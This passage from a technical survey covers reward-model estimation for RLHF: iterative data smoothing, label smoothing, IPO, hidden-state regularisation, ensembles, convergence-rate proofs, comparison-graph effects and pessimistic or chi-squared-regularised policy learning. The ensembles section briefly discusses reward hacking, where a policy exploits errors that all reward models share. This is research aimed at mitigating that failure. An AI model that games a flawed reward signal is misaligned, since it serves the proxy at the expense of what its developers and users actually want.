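The method works because the two updates run at different speeds. If m of the n comparisons concern a given pair, the pair's reward gap moves at a speed proportional to αm/n, while its labels move at speed β regardless of m. Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.03 for the earlier dataset, with each gap treated as a separate parameter. The gap between responses 1 and 2 then adjusts about 30 times faster than its labels, so it reaches roughly the right value, 1, before the labels have changed much. The gap between responses 1 and 3 adjusts about 30 times more slowly than its label. The model initially predicts 50% for that pair, and the label drops from 1 to about 0.5 before the gap has moved by more than 0.02. After that, the comparison has almost no effect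 on the gap.

For the tabular case, in which each response has its own reward, Zhu and colleagues turn this argument into a theorem about a single pair. They replace the two updates with differential equations. Let f be the fraction of the pair's m comparisons that the first response won, and stop at a time T when βT is at most a small number ε. Then the predicted probability differs from f by at most

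max( 2(1 − e^(−ε)), e^(−f(1−f)αmT) ).

With f = 0.73, ε = 0.01 and αmT = 20, both terms are about 0.02, so the prediction is within 2 percentage points of the observed win rate. Since f approaches the true probability as m grows, predictions for pairs compared many times end up close to that probability.

The theorem is less useful for rare pairs. If every comparison of a pair has the same winner, f(1 − f) is zero and the bound becomes 1, which any prediction satisfies. These are exactly the pairs with infinite estimates, and only the informal argument about speeds applies to them. Under the theorem, the equations also reach equilibrium only when the two rewards are equal, so training would have to stop before then or the model would lose everything it had learned. That result depends on the simplification of using one shared label for both outcomes of a pair, whereas the algorithm keeps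 a separate label for each comparison.

With separate labels, the endpoint is much more reassuring, at least for linear rewards. Let θ start at zero, let zᵢ be the winner's features minus the loser's, and let the steps be small. The weights move at rate (α/n) Σᵢ zᵢ(yᵢ − pᵢ), and each label moves at rate β(pᵢ − yᵢ). The two movements are proportional, so at every moment

θ = (α/(βn)) Σᵢ zᵢ(1 − yᵢ).

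Training converges when each label equals the model's prediction. Substituting yᵢ = pᵢ into this formula gives (β/α)θ = (1/n) Σᵢ zᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which is exactly the condition for minimising the average logistic loss on the original labels plus a quadratic penalty with λ = β/α. In this setting, iterative data smoothing therefore leads to the penalised estimate, with the same benefits and bias. In the example with β = 0.03, the gap between responses 1 and 2 eventually falls from about 1 to 0.87.

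Zhu and colleagues first tested iterative data smoothing on a larger version of their hard example, with 60 comparisons spread over 10 or 20 responses, α = 0.01 and β = 0.001. They compared it with plain maximum likelihood and with a pessimistic version that lowers the rewards of rarely compared responses. The test loss, averaged over all pairs, eventually rose for both alternatives but kept falling for iterative data smoothing. As they loosened the KL penalty, only the policy based on smoothed labels approached the best possible reward. They ran a single random seed and note that the outcome depends heavily on the sample. They also suggest that the pessimistic method failed because its theory requires bounded rewards and the rewards in this test were unbounded.

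The neural-network tests used the set-up described earlier, with a 6-billion-parameter model in place of human raters. Maximum likelihood overfitted, but the test loss of iterative data smoothing kept falling until it levelled off. For each method, Zhu and colleagues then trained a 125-million-parameter policy against the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. The policy's true reward, as scored by the 6-billion-parameter model, began to fall within a few thousand steps under the maximum likelihood reward but kept rising under the smoothed reward. On a second dataset, of summaries, the two methods had similar test loss and accuracy, but the policies still differed clearly in reward.

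These results are encouraging, but they barely test the two-speed theory. The theory requires the labels of well-measured comparisons to stay nearly fixed, but the neural-network experiments used β = 0.7, so the original labels kept 30% of their weight after one epoch, 9% after two and less than 3% after three. In practice, the method was closer to self-distillation, in which a model trains on its own earlier predictions. The team also used early stopping, restoring the best checkpoint at the end of each epoch because poor labels from one epoch could damage the next. The true reward came from another model, not from people.

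A second version of the algorithm overfitted and performed worse than the first in preliminary experiments. It keeps the original labels and multiplies each comparison's loss by a weight max(2cᵢ − 1, 0), where the confidence cᵢ starts at 1 and moves towards the model's prediction. This version has a theoretical advantage, since with unlimited data the true rewards are a stationary point. Zhu and colleagues conclude that behaviour with unlimited data may be a poor guide when samples are few relative to parameters. The second version probably failed because its targets are still 0 and 1, so any comparison the model already agrees with keeps its weight and continues to widen the reward gap.

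### Fixed soft labels

A simpler approach is to soften the labels once, before training. Label smoothing replaces the target of 1 with 1 − ε, so the loss on a single comparison is lowest at a reward gap of log[(1 − ε)/ε], which is 2.2 points for ε = 0.1 and 6.9 for ε = 0.001. For Command A's reward model, Cohere used targets of 0.999 for its most trusted comparisons and 0.5 for ties. It based the other targets on the strength of human preferences or the predictions of several reward models.

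Labels that reflect real disagreement add information. Uniform smoothing only limits confidence, and it treats a pair with one comparison the same as a pair with a thousand. With ε = 0.1, a true reward gap of 1 becomes 0.8 and a true gap of 4 becomes 2.0, even with unlimited data. If response 3 wins its only comparison, it still leads response 1 by 2.2 points. Uniform smoothing slightly reduced accuracy on held-out comparisons in the experiments in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2024). But accuracy doesn't measure overconfidence, which is the fault that smoothing mainly addresses.

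### The squared loss of IPO

DPO has no separate reward model to penalise, so Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues changed what the policy maximises. Their method, identity preference optimisation (IPO), replaces a response's reward with the probability that it beats a response drawn from the sampling policy μ. The closed form from the KL-regularised objective still applies, and the optimal policy is

π(a|x) ∝ π0(a|x)·exp(η P*(a ≻ μ | x)).

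A probability lies between 0 and 1, so the exponent can differ by at most η between two responses, even when everyone prefers the same one. The policy therefore stays a finite distance from the reference policy.

For training on individual comparisons, this becomes a squared loss. With h again standing for the log-ratio that DPO fits, the IPO loss is

(h − η/2)².

Every comparison thus has the same finite target, η/2. In the DPO example, the reference policy gives each of two responses half the time and a⁺ wins every comparison. DPO's policy then always gives a⁺, while IPO's gives it with probability σ(η/2), which is 62% at η = 1 and 51% at η = 0.1. A stronger KL penalty (smaller η) therefore does keep IPO's policy closer to the reference.

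If a⁺ wins only a fraction f of the comparisons, the squared loss is lowest at h = (2f − 1)η/2. This compresses the differences between strong preferences. As the win rate rises from 90% to 99%, the reward gap under the Bradley–Terry model more than doubles, from 2.2 to 4.6, but IPO's log-ratio rises only from 0.40η to 0.49η. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) likewise argues that a uniform target weakens the training signal from clear preferences and amplifies it for marginal ones.

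The finite target can also leave a pair in the wrong order. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that this happens whenever the reference policy's log-odds against the preferred response exceed the target. In the earlier example, the reference policy answers "Zuma" 80% of the time and "Ramaphosa", the right answer, 20%. At η = 1, a policy that fits IPO's target perfectly answers "Ramaphosa" only 29% of the time, and η must exceed 2.8 before it gives that answer more than half the time. The strong penalty at η = 1 partly explains this, but the Bradley–Terry target policy reaches 65% under the same penalty.

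Like a cap, IPO limits the effect of an unlucky comparison but doesn't correct it. If response 3 wins its only comparison with response 1, IPO still gives it the highest probability. With η = 1 and a uniform reference policy, that probability is 48%, while under DPO it approaches 100%. The two methods also need different penalty strengths. In a simulated comparison by Tang and colleagues, IPO's squared loss performed best at a strength of about 1, and most of the other losses at around 10, so testing methods at the same strength can make one look much better than another.

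### Regularising the hidden states

None of these methods gives the model new information about responses unlike those in the data. For such responses, a neural reward model depends on the features it learned in pretraining, and fine-tuning can damage them. The new output layer starts with random weights, and its early gradients distort the features beneath it. Yang and colleagues try to prevent this by keeping the original text-generating output layer alongside the reward layer. Both layers read the same hidden states, the network's internal representation of the text, and the training loss is

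(1 − α)·(logistic loss on comparisons) + α·(text-generation loss).

The second term keeps the hidden states useful for producing text. In its simplest version, it rewards the model for giving the preferred response a high probability.

Yang and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model on either 400,000 or 40,000 comparisons. The table gives its accuracy in percent on held-out comparisons from the same source and on two datasets from other sources, with the figure for the larger training set first.

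| Method | Held-out comparisons | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | 72.1 / 68.8 | 73.4 / 70.3 | 71.2 / 69.1 |
| Label smoothing | 71.5 / 68.5 | 72.1 / 68.8 | 71.2 / 71.9 |
| Ensemble of three | 72.8 / 69.9 | 76.8 / 72.2 | 73.7 / 71.1 |
| Hidden-state regularisation | 73.2 / 71.5 | 79.8 / 78.7 | 73.4 / 73.0 |

On both outside datasets, the regularised model trained on 40,000 comparisons beat the standard model trained on ten times as many. The gains on held-out comparisons were much smaller, as expected if the method mainly helps with unfamiliar responses. Freezing the pretrained features entirely worked much less well, scoring 63.8% on held-out comparisons, so the features need some adjustment. The method adds a weight α to tune and does not stop the reward layer's own estimates from growing without limit.

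Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *VRM*, constrain the features in another way. Their model represents each prompt and response by probability distributions over a few hidden variables, and training applies a KL penalty when these distributions move away from a fixed prior. They prove a bound on the error rate for new comparisons, but its complexity term sums the KL penalties of all N training pairs, divides by about 2N and takes the square root, so more data alone doesn't shrink it. An average penalty of 0.5 per pair adds about 50 percentage points to the bound, which makes it useless. The average penalty has to fall to 0.02 for the term to add only 10 points.

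### Ensembles

An ensemble trains several reward models and combines their scores. Early work, including *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three ways to combine them: the average score, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement between models. Averaging reduces random error. The other two methods also penalise responses on which the models disagree, which makes them a practical form of pessimism.

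Whether the models disagree in the right places depends on how they differ. If all of them train on the same comparisons, response 3's lucky win inflates its score in every model. If each model instead trains on a bootstrap sample, drawn from the dataset with replacement, any given comparison is missing from about 37% of the samples. The chance that at least one model trained without the lucky win is then 75% with three models and 99% with ten.

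*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that if reward models are unbiased, the true reward of a policy trained on the average of k models approaches that of the optimally aligned policy at a rate of 1/√k. Here k is the number of reward models, not the number of comparisons. Unbiasedness is a demanding assumption. If the models' errors have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, averaging three models cuts the variance by a third, and averaging infinitely many cuts it only by half, because averaging doesn't reduce error that all the models share.

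Evidence from language models points to this limit. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that ensembles are more robust to optimisation when their members come from separate pretraining runs than when they share a pretrained model and differ only in fine-tuning seed. Even the more diverse ensembles do not eliminate reward hacking, because all members share some failures. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) also notes that all members may make the same errors on responses far from the training data.

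Building an ensemble from separate pretraining runs also takes the most compute. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists designs that need less, such as several output layers on one shared network, small sets of added weights known as LoRA adapters, and a single model made by averaging the weights of several. In one comparison it cites, LoRA ensembles resisted reward hacking better than ensembles of output layers. But the more of the network the members share, the more likely they are to overrate the same unfamiliar responses, and when they do, their agreement doesn't show that the score is right.

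## How fast does the estimated reward approach the true one?

When raters compare a single pair of responses n times, the squared difference between the first response's observed win rate and its true win probability p averages p(1 − p)/n. The squared error therefore falls as 1/n, and in general no estimator can converge faster. With a true reward gap of 1 (p ≈ 0.73) and 1,000 comparisons, the typical error is 1.4 percentage points in the win rate, or about 0.07 in the estimated gap.

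A reward model has to cover many prompts and responses, and most of them appear in only one comparison. The 1/n rate still holds if the comparisons are independent, raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the set of candidate reward functions includes the true one and is not too large.

### The proof for a finite class

The appendix of *Beyond RLHF* proves this for a finite class Π (Proposition 12) and describes the result as mostly classical. The candidates in Π are policies, but the argument depends only on the preference probabilities they imply. Let p_r be the probability that candidate r gives to "a beats b", and let p* be the true probability.

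1. **Likelihood ratio.** Let Λ(r) be the probability of the observed choices under r, divided by their probability under the truth. The MLE r̂ has the highest likelihood of any candidate, and the truth is a candidate, so Λ(r̂) ≥ 1. It remains to show that a candidate far from the truth rarely reaches 1.

2. **Square root.** The average of Λ(r) is no help, because it is exactly 1 for every candidate. The square root is more useful. For one comparison, the average square root of the ratio is √(p_r p*) + √((1 − p_r)(1 − p*)), which equals 1 if p_r = p* and is smaller otherwise. Averaged over pairs, the shortfall from 1 is the squared Hellinger distance,

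   h²(r) = ½ E[(√p_r − √p*)² + (√(1 − p_r) − √(1 − p*))²].

3. **Many comparisons.** Since the comparisons are independent, the average of √Λ(r) over n of them is (1 − h²(r))ⁿ, which is at most exp(−n h²(r)). A non-negative quantity with average A reaches 1 with probability at most A. So r matches the likelihood of the truth with probability at most exp(−n h²(r)).

4. **Union bound.** If h²(r) exceeds ln(|Π|/δ)/n, that probability is below δ/|Π|. There are at most |Π| such candidates, so the chance that any of them matches the truth is at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, therefore, h²(r̂) ≤ ln(|Π|/δ)/n.

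5. **Back to probabilities.** Since (p_r − p*)² = (√p_r − √p*)²(√p_r + √p*)² and the last factor is at most 4, h²(r) is at least ¼ E[(p_r − p*)²]. Hence E[(p_r̂ − p*)²] ≤ 4 ln(|Π|/δ)/n.

This is the bound quoted earlier. The constant 4 in it can be replaced by 2, because (√p_r + √p*)² and (√(1 − p_r) + √(1 − p*))² add up to at most 4, so they cannot both be close to 4.

Suppose the true probability is 73% for every pair and a candidate predicts 50%. Each comparison then multiplies the average of √Λ by 0.972. After 100 comparisons, the probability that the candidate fits the data at least as well as the truth is at most 6%. After 583, it is at most one in 20 million, so the chance that any of a million such candidates does so is at most 5%.

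The squared error shrinks at rate 1/n rather than 1/√n because the proof compares each candidate's loss with the true reward's loss on the same data. If a candidate's probabilities are off by about ε, its expected loss exceeds that of the true reward by order ε². The difference between the two losses varies by only order ε from one comparison to the next, so the noise in its average is of order ε/√n. The candidate can fit the data as well as the true reward only while ε² is at most of order ε/√n, which means ε² is at most of order 1/n. A cruder proof bounds the noise in each candidate's loss separately, by order 1/√n, and concludes only that ε² is at most of order 1/√n.

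This is consistent with the earlier three-response example, in which the expected test loss was infinite. Response 3 appeared in a comparison with probability 1/n, so even a completely wrong prediction about it adds at most 1/n to the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, whereas the logistic loss is unbounded.

The bound depends on the size of the class only through its logarithm, but that logarithm can still be large for a neural network. A linear reward model with 4,096 weights, each stored in 16 bits, has 2^65,536 possible settings, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 45,000. The bound then requires about 18 million comparisons to guarantee a typical error of 10 percentage points. For a network with a billion trainable weights, the bound is useless at any realistic n.

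### From preference probabilities to rewards

A small error in probability implies a small error in reward only where the logistic function σ is steep enough. Its slope at z is at least ¼e^(−|z|). If no candidate allows a reward gap larger than D, then

|σ(u) − σ(v)| ≥ ¼e^(−D) |u − v|

for any two allowed gaps u and v. Squaring this and inserting the bound from step 5 shows that the mean squared error in reward gaps is at most 64 e^(2D) ln(|Π|/δ)/n, where e^(2D) is the exponential factor mentioned earlier.

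*Beyond RLHF* states the result for rewards centred on their average under the sampling policy μ. The two responses in a comparison are independent draws from μ, so the squared error in their gap is, on average, twice the squared error in one centred reward. This gives

E[(r̂ − r*)²] ≤ 32 e^(2D) ln(|Π|/δ)/n.

The paper prints 8 instead of 32 because one step leaves the factor ¼ unsquared. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* contains the same mistake. For rewards between 0 and 1, it bounds the sum of squared errors in reward gaps over all n comparisons by 2e·ln(N/δ), where N is the size of the reward class, but squaring the slope gives 4e²·ln(N/δ), about five times as much. Neither correction affects the rate, which the second result makes easier to picture. The total squared error over the dataset stays bounded however many comparisons there are, so the average falls as 1/n.

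### Linear rewards

For a linear reward θ·φ(x,a), the class is infinite and ln|Π| has to be replaced. In their 2023 paper on pairwise and K-wise comparisons, Zhu and colleagues replace it with the number of features d. Let zᵢ again be the winner's features minus the loser's, and let Σ = (1/n) Σᵢ zᵢzᵢᵀ be the data covariance. They measure the error v = θ̂ − θ* in the norm that Σ defines,

‖v‖_Σ = √(vᵀΣv) = √((1/n) Σᵢ (v·zᵢ)²).

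Since v·zᵢ is the error in the reward gap of comparison i, ‖v‖_Σ is the root-mean-square error over the pairs in the data. Their Lemma 3.1 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖v‖_(Σ+λI) ≤ C √( (d + log(1/δ))/(m²n) + λB² ),

where m is the smallest slope of σ over the allowed rewards, B is the largest allowed length of θ, and C is a constant. The small number λ > 0 deals with directions that the data never test. If the comparisons test every direction, λ can be zero and the bound is of order √(d/n). Its square is d/n, the same 1/n rate as for a finite class, because the norm is a typical error rather than a squared one.

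When Σ is invertible, the d/n rate follows from a short argument. Let g be the gradient of the average loss at the true θ*. The loss curves upwards by at least m in every direction, measured in the Σ norm, so the loss at θ̂ is at least the loss at θ* plus g·v + (m/2)‖v‖²_Σ. Since θ̂ minimises the loss, (m/2)‖v‖²_Σ ≤ −g·v. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, −g·v is at most ‖g‖·‖v‖_Σ, with g measured in the norm of Σ⁻¹, so ‖v‖_Σ ≤ (2/m)‖g‖. The gradient is an average of n independent noise terms with mean zero, one per rater's choice, and its expected squared norm is at most d/(4n). The expected value of ‖v‖²_Σ is therefore at most d/(m²n).

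When the compared responses have similar rewards, standard large-sample theory gives a sharper estimate of the mean squared error in a reward gap: 4d/n, where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons. With the 4,096 features of LLaMA 7B and 100,000 comparisons, the mean squared error is about 0.16, so the typical error is about 0.4.

The error in the Σ norm can be small even when individual weights are far off. Suppose there are two features, and compared responses always differ by 1 in the first but differ by 1 in the second only once in a thousand comparisons. If the squared error in the Σ norm is 0.01, the first weight is off by at most 0.1, but the second may be off by 3.2.

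### How the comparison graph sets the error

The same problem is easiest to see with a fixed set of d items, each with its own reward. The comparisons form a graph in which each item is a point and a line joins each pair that was compared. The data covariance is this graph's Laplacian L, a matrix that records how often each pair is compared. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) showed how the graph determines the accuracy of the estimated rewards.

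The squared error of the MLE in the norm of L is of order d/n for every connected graph, and a matching lower bound shows that no estimator improves on this by more than a constant factor. The ordinary squared error, summed over all items, depends on the graph. If raters compare all pairs equally often, this error is of order d²/n, which is the best possible. If the graph is a chain, where raters compare each item only with its neighbours, the error is between order d³/n and d⁴/n.

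Suppose 100 items have equal true rewards and raters make 99,000 comparisons. The figures below come from large-sample theory for the Bradley–Terry model.

| | Chain | All pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons of each compared pair | 1,000 | 20 |
| Typical error in the gap of a compared pair | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Typical error in one item's reward | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| Typical error in the gap between items 1 and 100 | 0.63 | 0.06 |

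The two designs are equally accurate on the pairs that raters compared. But in the chain, the estimated gap between items 1 and 100 is the sum of 99 estimated gaps, and their errors accumulate. With all pairs, the estimate combines 20 direct comparisons with evidence from the 98 routes that pass through a third item.

In this example the chain's total error grows as d³/n, the lower end of the range that Shah and colleagues prove. They conjecture that the exact rate for any graph is the trace of the Laplacian's pseudoinverse divided by n, but they prove this only for raters who give a numerical difference instead of a choice. Comparing each item only with one common baseline gives an error of order d²/n, the same order as comparing all pairs, though in the example its total squared error is roughly twice as large.

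The chain can recover the rewards only because Bradley–Terry gaps add up. *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons* (2017) studies models with weaker assumptions, including one in which the better item of any pair wins with the same probability. In these models, some error remains even with a connected graph and unlimited data if a large share of the items are never compared with one another, as with every second item in a chain.

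### Neural reward models

The comparison graph of a language-model dataset is usually far less connected than a chain. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, contrast it with a public chatbot arena, where 130 models met in 1.7 million comparisons, or over 26,000 per model. In reward modelling, N responses typically appear in only N/2 comparisons, while estimating N separate rewards requires at least order N log N. The graph consists of isolated pairs, so rewards can be compared across pairs only through features that the responses share.

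Sun and colleagues treat the reward as an unknown smooth function of the feature vector φ(x,a), or embedding, which has d entries and stays fixed. Let s measure smoothness: with s = 1 the reward changes at a limited rate, and with s = 2 its slope does too. They fit a neural network by maximum likelihood and bound a version of the KL divergence between true and predicted preferences that caps the log-ratio, which avoids the infinite losses of the three-response example. Up to logarithmic factors, the bound is of order

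n^(−(1+α)s / ((1+α)s + d)).

Here α, between 0 and 1, is larger when fewer compared pairs have preference probabilities near 0 or 1. If rewards are bounded, α can equal 1, and the exponent becomes −2s/(2s + d), the classical exponent for estimating a smooth function. The squared error in preference probability falls at least this fast, and so does the squared error in reward gaps where preferences are not too extreme.

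This rate is slower than 1/n because a fixed number of parameters can't represent every smooth function, so the model has to grow with the data. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), which also estimates how much the noise varies and needs an extra kind of label to do so, a model with K parameters has an approximation error of order K^(−s/d) and a sampling error of order √(K/n). Adding parameters therefore reduces the first error but increases the second. The parameters are like cells that tile the embedding space. In ten dimensions, halving the width of every cell takes 1,024 times as many cells. The two errors balance at K = n^(d/(2s+d)), which gives an error of order n^(−s/(2s+d)), or n^(−2s/(2s+d)) when squared.

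| Dimension d | Smoothness s | Squared error falls as | Data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | n^(−0.80) | 2.4 times as much |
| 10 | 2 | n^(−0.29) | 11 times |
| 100 | 2 | n^(−0.04) | 67 million times |
| 4,096 | 2 | n^(−0.001) | 2^1,025 times |
| 4,096 | 4,096 | n^(−0.67) | 2.8 times |

Reward models clearly learn faster than the rate in the fourth row, which is for the worst function of the given smoothness. A real reward probably depends on far fewer than 4,096 directions, or is close to linear in the embedding, in which case the d/n rate applies. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the features of meaningful text lie near a low-dimensional surface, but none of these neural rates uses that structure.

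The theorem of Sun and colleagues also assumes that training comes close to the global minimum of the loss, that most of the network's weights are zero, and that the embedding stays fixed, although developers often fine-tune the whole model. Its logarithmic factors amount to at least log³ n, which is about 2,600 at a million comparisons. With d = 10 and s = 2, the power of n is about 0.02, so the bound is around 50 even before its unknown constants are included, which is too large to guarantee anything. Because the same network scores both responses, d is the dimension of one embedding rather than of the two combined, which makes the rate faster.

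A slower rate in a theorem can also come from the proof. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) studies a similar problem, and the part of its regret bound for the squared reward error is of order n^(−s/(2s+d)). *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* has the same exponent, but for the unsquared error. Luo and colleagues use the cruder method described above, bounding the sampling noise in each candidate's loss separately, so their bound on the squared error cannot shrink faster than 1/√n, however smooth the reward is. Sun and colleagues compare each candidate with the true reward, and their bound on the squared error approaches 1/n as s grows.

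The choice of comparisons also affects the constants. Sun and colleagues conclude from the slope of σ that raters should compare responses with fairly similar rewards. Their experiments, which used a reward model in place of human raters, seem to contradict this. When the two responses to a prompt were close in quality, the resulting reward models were often uninformative, and comparing responses to different prompts helped substantially.

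A reward θz with a single weight θ reconciles the two. The information that one comparison gives about θ is proportional to p(1 − p)z², so a larger feature difference z helps until the outcome becomes too predictable. The best reward gap is about 2.4, where the better response wins 92% of the time. A gap of 0.5 gives about a seventh as much information, and a gap of 6 about a fifth. Comparing responses across prompts can produce larger gaps, but raters must then judge answers to different questions on a common scale.

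## How fast does a policy that only maximises reward approach the best one?

### Two responses and three rates

The same comparisons can give three different rates, depending on what counts as an error. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, the first better by Δ points, and raters who follow the Bradley–Terry model compare them n times. The estimated gap d is the log-odds of the first response's win rate. When Δ is small, the squared error of d averages about 4/n, so d is typically off by about 2/√n.

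A policy that only maximises the fitted reward always gives the apparent winner. It gives the wrong response when d is negative, which has a probability of about Φ(−Δ√n/2), where Φ is the normal distribution function. Each mistake costs Δ points, so the expected regret is about

Δ · Φ(−Δ√n/2).

At Δ = 2/√n the regret is about 0.32/√n, close to the maximum of 0.34/√n over all gaps. The regret peaks at an intermediate gap because a mistake loses less reward when the gap is smaller and is less likely when the gap is larger. If Δ stays fixed as n grows, the regret falls exponentially. With Δ = 1, for example, each extra comparison multiplies an upper bound on the chance of a mistake by 0.89.

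The third rate appears with a KL penalty. If the reference policy gives each response half the time, the learned policy gives the first response with probability σ(ηd), while the target gives it with probability σ(ηΔ). For a small error in d, the regularised gap is roughly (η/2)·q(1 − q)·(d − Δ)², where q = σ(ηΔ). When q is near 1/2, this averages η/(2n). The formula holds only when η is well below √n, since otherwise the learned policy may give the wrong response almost every time.

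The table uses n = 10,000 and η = 1. The typical error in the estimated gap is about 0.02 in every row.

| True gap Δ | Chance of picking the worse response | Regret of the apparent winner | Regularised gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 46% | 0.0009 | 0.00005 |
| 0.02 | 16% | 0.0032 | 0.00005 |
| 0.05 | 0.6% | 0.0003 | 0.00005 |
| 0.1 | 3 in 10 million | 0.00000003 | 0.00005 |
| 1 | below 10⁻⁵⁰⁰ | below 10⁻⁵⁰⁰ | 0.00005 |

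Regret is much larger than the regularised gap for near-ties, but far smaller for clear preferences. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) explains that regret is smaller for clear preferences because it is zero as soon as the fitted reward ranks the best response first, whereas the regularised gap is zero only when every probability in the policy is right.

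### Why the general bound is 1/√n

Let V(π) be the expected true reward of a policy, with no KL penalty, and let V̂(π) be its expected reward under the fitted model r̂. In this section, π* always gives the best response and π̂ maximises V̂. The regret splits into three parts:

V(π*) − V(π̂) = [V(π*) − V̂(π*)] + [V̂(π*) − V̂(π̂)] + [V̂(π̂) − V(π̂)].

The middle part cannot be positive, because π̂ maximises V̂. The first part is the amount by which r̂ underestimates the reward of the best responses, and the last is the amount by which it overestimates the reward of the responses π̂ produces. Both are linear in the reward error. The squared reward error falls as 1/n under the conditions of the previous section, so this bound on regret falls as 1/√n.

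Small errors often leave the policy's choice unchanged, which the bound does not account for. If the true gap is 1 and the estimate is 0.98, the policy loses nothing, but the bound still allows for a loss of 0.02. On easy problems, regret can therefore fall much faster than the bound.

The first part is small if the comparisons cover the best responses well, but the last part depends on the responses π̂ produces, which are often ones whose reward r̂ overestimates. A guarantee for such a greedy policy therefore usually requires good coverage of every policy the learner might output.

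### A greedy policy that does not improve

Zhu and colleagues' 2023 paper on pairwise and K-wise comparisons gives an example of what can happen without that coverage. The example has one prompt and four responses with linear rewards, and the true weights are −1 for the first feature and 0.1 for the second.

| Response | Features | True reward | Comparisons that include it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | −0.9 | n − 1 |
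| 2 | (1, 0) | −1.0 | n |
| 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | (0, 1) | 0.1 | 0 |

Raters compare response 1 with response 2 in n − 1 of the n comparisons, which measures the second weight accurately. Only the remaining comparison, between responses 2 and 3, tests the first weight. Response 2 wins it with probability σ(−1), or 27%. When it does, the estimated first weight is positive, so the greedy policy chooses response 1 or 2 and loses at least 1 point compared with response 4. As n grows, the expected regret approaches 0.27. The proof uses rounder numbers and gives a lower bound of 0.1 for every n above 1.

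As in the three-response example with capped rewards, one noisy comparison decides the ranking even though the estimates are bounded.

### Pessimistic maximum likelihood

The remedy that Zhu and colleagues propose is to lower each policy's estimated reward by an amount that reflects its uncertainty. Let φ̄(π) be the average feature vector of the responses that π gives, and let f be a high-probability bound on the error of the estimated weights, measured in the Σ norm of the previous section. It is of order √(d/n), where d is now the number of features. The pessimistic policy maximises

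V̂(π) − f · ‖φ̄(π) − v‖, with the norm defined by Σ⁻¹.

Up to a constant, this is π's lowest expected reward under any weights within distance f of the MLE. The penalty uses a reference vector v because comparisons only give information about differences in reward. Without v, the penalty could be huge for two responses even when the data give a precise estimate of their difference in reward. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as v.

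If response 3 is the reference in the four-response example and f = c/√n, the penalty on responses 1 and 2 stays at about c however large n becomes, while the penalty on response 4 is about c/√n. Response 4's penalty shrinks because raters tested its only non-zero feature n − 1 times, even though they never saw the response itself. The bound on the weights keeps every estimated reward below about 1.6, so if c exceeds that, the policy never chooses response 1 or 2. It chooses response 3 at first, which gives a regret of 0.1, and switches to response 4 once response 4's estimated reward exceeds its penalty.

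The general proof uses the same three-part split, with the pessimistic value in place of V̂. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true weights lie within distance f of the MLE, so the pessimistic value of π̂ is no higher than its true value. The last part of the split is then at most zero, which leaves

regret ≤ 2f · ‖φ̄(π*) − v‖.

If Λ denotes the norm on the right, the regret is of order Λ√(d/n), apart from the factor for the flattest part of the logistic curve. The data need to cover only the best policy well, a principle that comes from reinforcement learning on fixed datasets. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces it through a choice among a few options with noisy rewards, where the coverage coefficient is one divided by the best option's share of the data.

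No method can improve on the order Λ√(d/n) for every problem. To prove this, Zhu and colleagues construct problems with d/3 prompts and three responses each. For each prompt, one response is either slightly better or slightly worse than another, and only a fraction 2/Λ² of the comparisons help to tell which. They set the difference at order Λ√(d/n), just too small to detect, so any learner often guesses wrong. As in the two-response example, this difference shrinks as n grows.

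This limit applies to regret. When the objective itself includes a KL penalty, coverage of a single policy can be enough for the 1/n rate. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) proves this for forward KL.

### Pessimism through a stronger penalty

The pessimistic MLE is hard to compute for a neural reward model. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty developers already use may have a similar effect. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) argues that the KL penalty is too weak and replaces it with one based on the χ² divergence, which grows much faster when a policy shifts probability to rare responses.

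They measure the coverage of a policy by

C(π) = E[π(a|x)/π0(a|x)], with a drawn from π.

C(π) is 1 plus twice the χ² divergence, so it equals 1 for the reference policy. If π always gives a response that π0 gives once in a thousand times, C(π) is 1,000, while the KL divergence is only 6.9. C(π) limits how much the reward error can grow when the policy changes. If the root-mean-square reward error on responses from π0 is ε, then by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the average error on responses from π is at most ε√C(π), or about 32ε in this example.

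Suppose π̂ maximises V̂(π) − C(π)/η, and let C* be the coverage coefficient of π*. Then the split gives

regret ≤ ε√C* + C*/η + [ε√C(π̂) − C(π̂)/η].

The first term is the error on the best responses, and the second is the regret that the penalty adds. The bracketed term is the error on the chosen responses minus the penalty on π̂. It is at most ηε²/4, however far π̂ moves from the reference policy. With η = 2√C*/ε, the three terms add up to at most 2ε√C*. Since ε² is of order 1/n, the regret is at most of order √(C*/n).

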